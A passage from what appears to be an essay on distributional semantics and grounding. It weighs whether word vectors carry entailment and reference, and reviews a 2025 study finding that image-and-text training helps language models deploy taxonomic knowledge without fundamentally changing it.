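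But a theory can distinguish expression meaning from speaker meaning and still include truth in expression meaning. Bender and Koller draw the same distinction, yet they require the conventional meaning of a sentence to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether the sentence is true. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* argues that keeping truth in the theory is useful because it supports logical reasoning.

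Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of "boot" also suggests that a word's connection to things is partly settled before a speaker uses it. In Britain the word can mean the storage space at the back of a car, and in Canada it means footwear. A speaker in Toronto can't mean the storage space just by intending to, because listeners have no way of knowing that intention. Convention therefore limits the meanings that a speaker's intentions can select. Westera and Boleda can reply that past use creates these limits and that the vector summarises past use.

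The entailment from "dog" to "animal" is a harder test of Westera and Boleda's view that entailment belongs only to what speakers mean on particular occasions. "There is a dog in the garden" implies "There is an animal in the garden" whoever says it and whichever dog they mean. Westera and Boleda can explain this stability by saying that speakers usually use "dog" to express the concept DOG, and that being a dog entails being an animal. They can also account for exceptions, such as when someone at a baseball game says "I'll have a dog with mustard".

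This explanation relies on a lasting fact about English, that "dog" normally expresses DOG, and that fact seems to belong in the word's meaning. Westera and Boleda could include it in THEWORDDOG as a fact about past use. That would leave unexplained how a hearer gets from the vector for "dog" to the concept DOG, which is very close to the original problem of getting from a vector to an extension. Their argument changes what the failed entailment experiments are evidence against, but it does not solve this problem.

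Not all formal semanticists regard that step as their job either. Futrell and Mahowald's April 2026 article replies to commentaries on their earlier work. In one of these, Goodale and Mascarenhas say that formal semantics has never explained much about the meanings of content words, and that this is a strength. It treats such words as placeholders and studies how meanings combine, which leaves others to determine which things are dogs.

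Futrell and Mahowald doubt that all formal semanticists would agree, and compare the field to Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. The discovery of DNA did not make Mendel's laws obsolete, but it would be odd to study only his ratios now that we know so much more. They suggest, as a proposal for research rather than a finding, that language models may have developed, without being designed to, the sort of system that *Frege in Space* tried to build by hand, with vectors for some expressions and functions for others.

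They also claim that if formal structure is central to linguistic competence, it should be recoverable from systems that have that competence. This seems too strong. Their article discusses sharks, which detect prey by its electric field, and dolphins, which use echoes. A language model could likewise get entailments right using a different method from people, so failing to find Montague's functions inside it would not show that people lack them.

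### What training on pictures adds

If entailment belongs to the concept of dogs and not to the word, images of dogs might help a model learn it. The simplest way to add visual information is to attach image features to a finished word vector, but *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* objects that the part learned from text remains as ungrounded as before. It recommends learning from text and perception together.

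*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions given further training on images and text. The test used no images. Each model read a description of a scene, perhaps with a dog on a surfboard, and answered questions such as whether the scene contained any mammals. To get credit, it also had to correctly answer four versions of the question in which an unrelated word, such as "fruit", replaced "mammal". The versions trained on images did better in six of the seven pairs.

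The researchers then asked the models directly about 276 pairs of words, with questions like "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" Most of the models did well, and training on images made little difference to their performance or to the static vectors at the bottom of the models. With or without the visual training, the cosine between a word and its hypernym was 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the cosine between unrelated words. The only statistically significant change was a small decrease.

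Visual training did seem to affect how a model used this knowledge in context. In the pair that Qin and colleagues examined most closely, the similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question was generally a better predictor of correct answers after the training. Correct answers were also more likely when a category's members looked alike. These are correlations, so they don't establish why the training helped.

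The results suggest that a language model can learn from text alone that dogs are animals. They are weaker evidence about what vision contributes to learning a language, because these models were trained on enormous amounts of text before they were trained on any pictures. Children learn in a different order. Bender and Koller cite research in which toddlers learned words for things that they and an adult were both attending to, and report that Dutch children who watch German television do not pick up German from it.

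The test did not measure reference either, since there was no dog to pick out. Only a model that accepts images can even attempt the question about jumping dogs. But in a summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, because an image is just another pattern of numbers to a system with the wrong learning history. On their account, reference depends on whether learning has selected internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. They think training on prediction can sometimes select such states. Word2vec's training selects the vector for "dog" only for predicting nearby words, so that vector would meet their condition only if predicting those words well required information about dogs.
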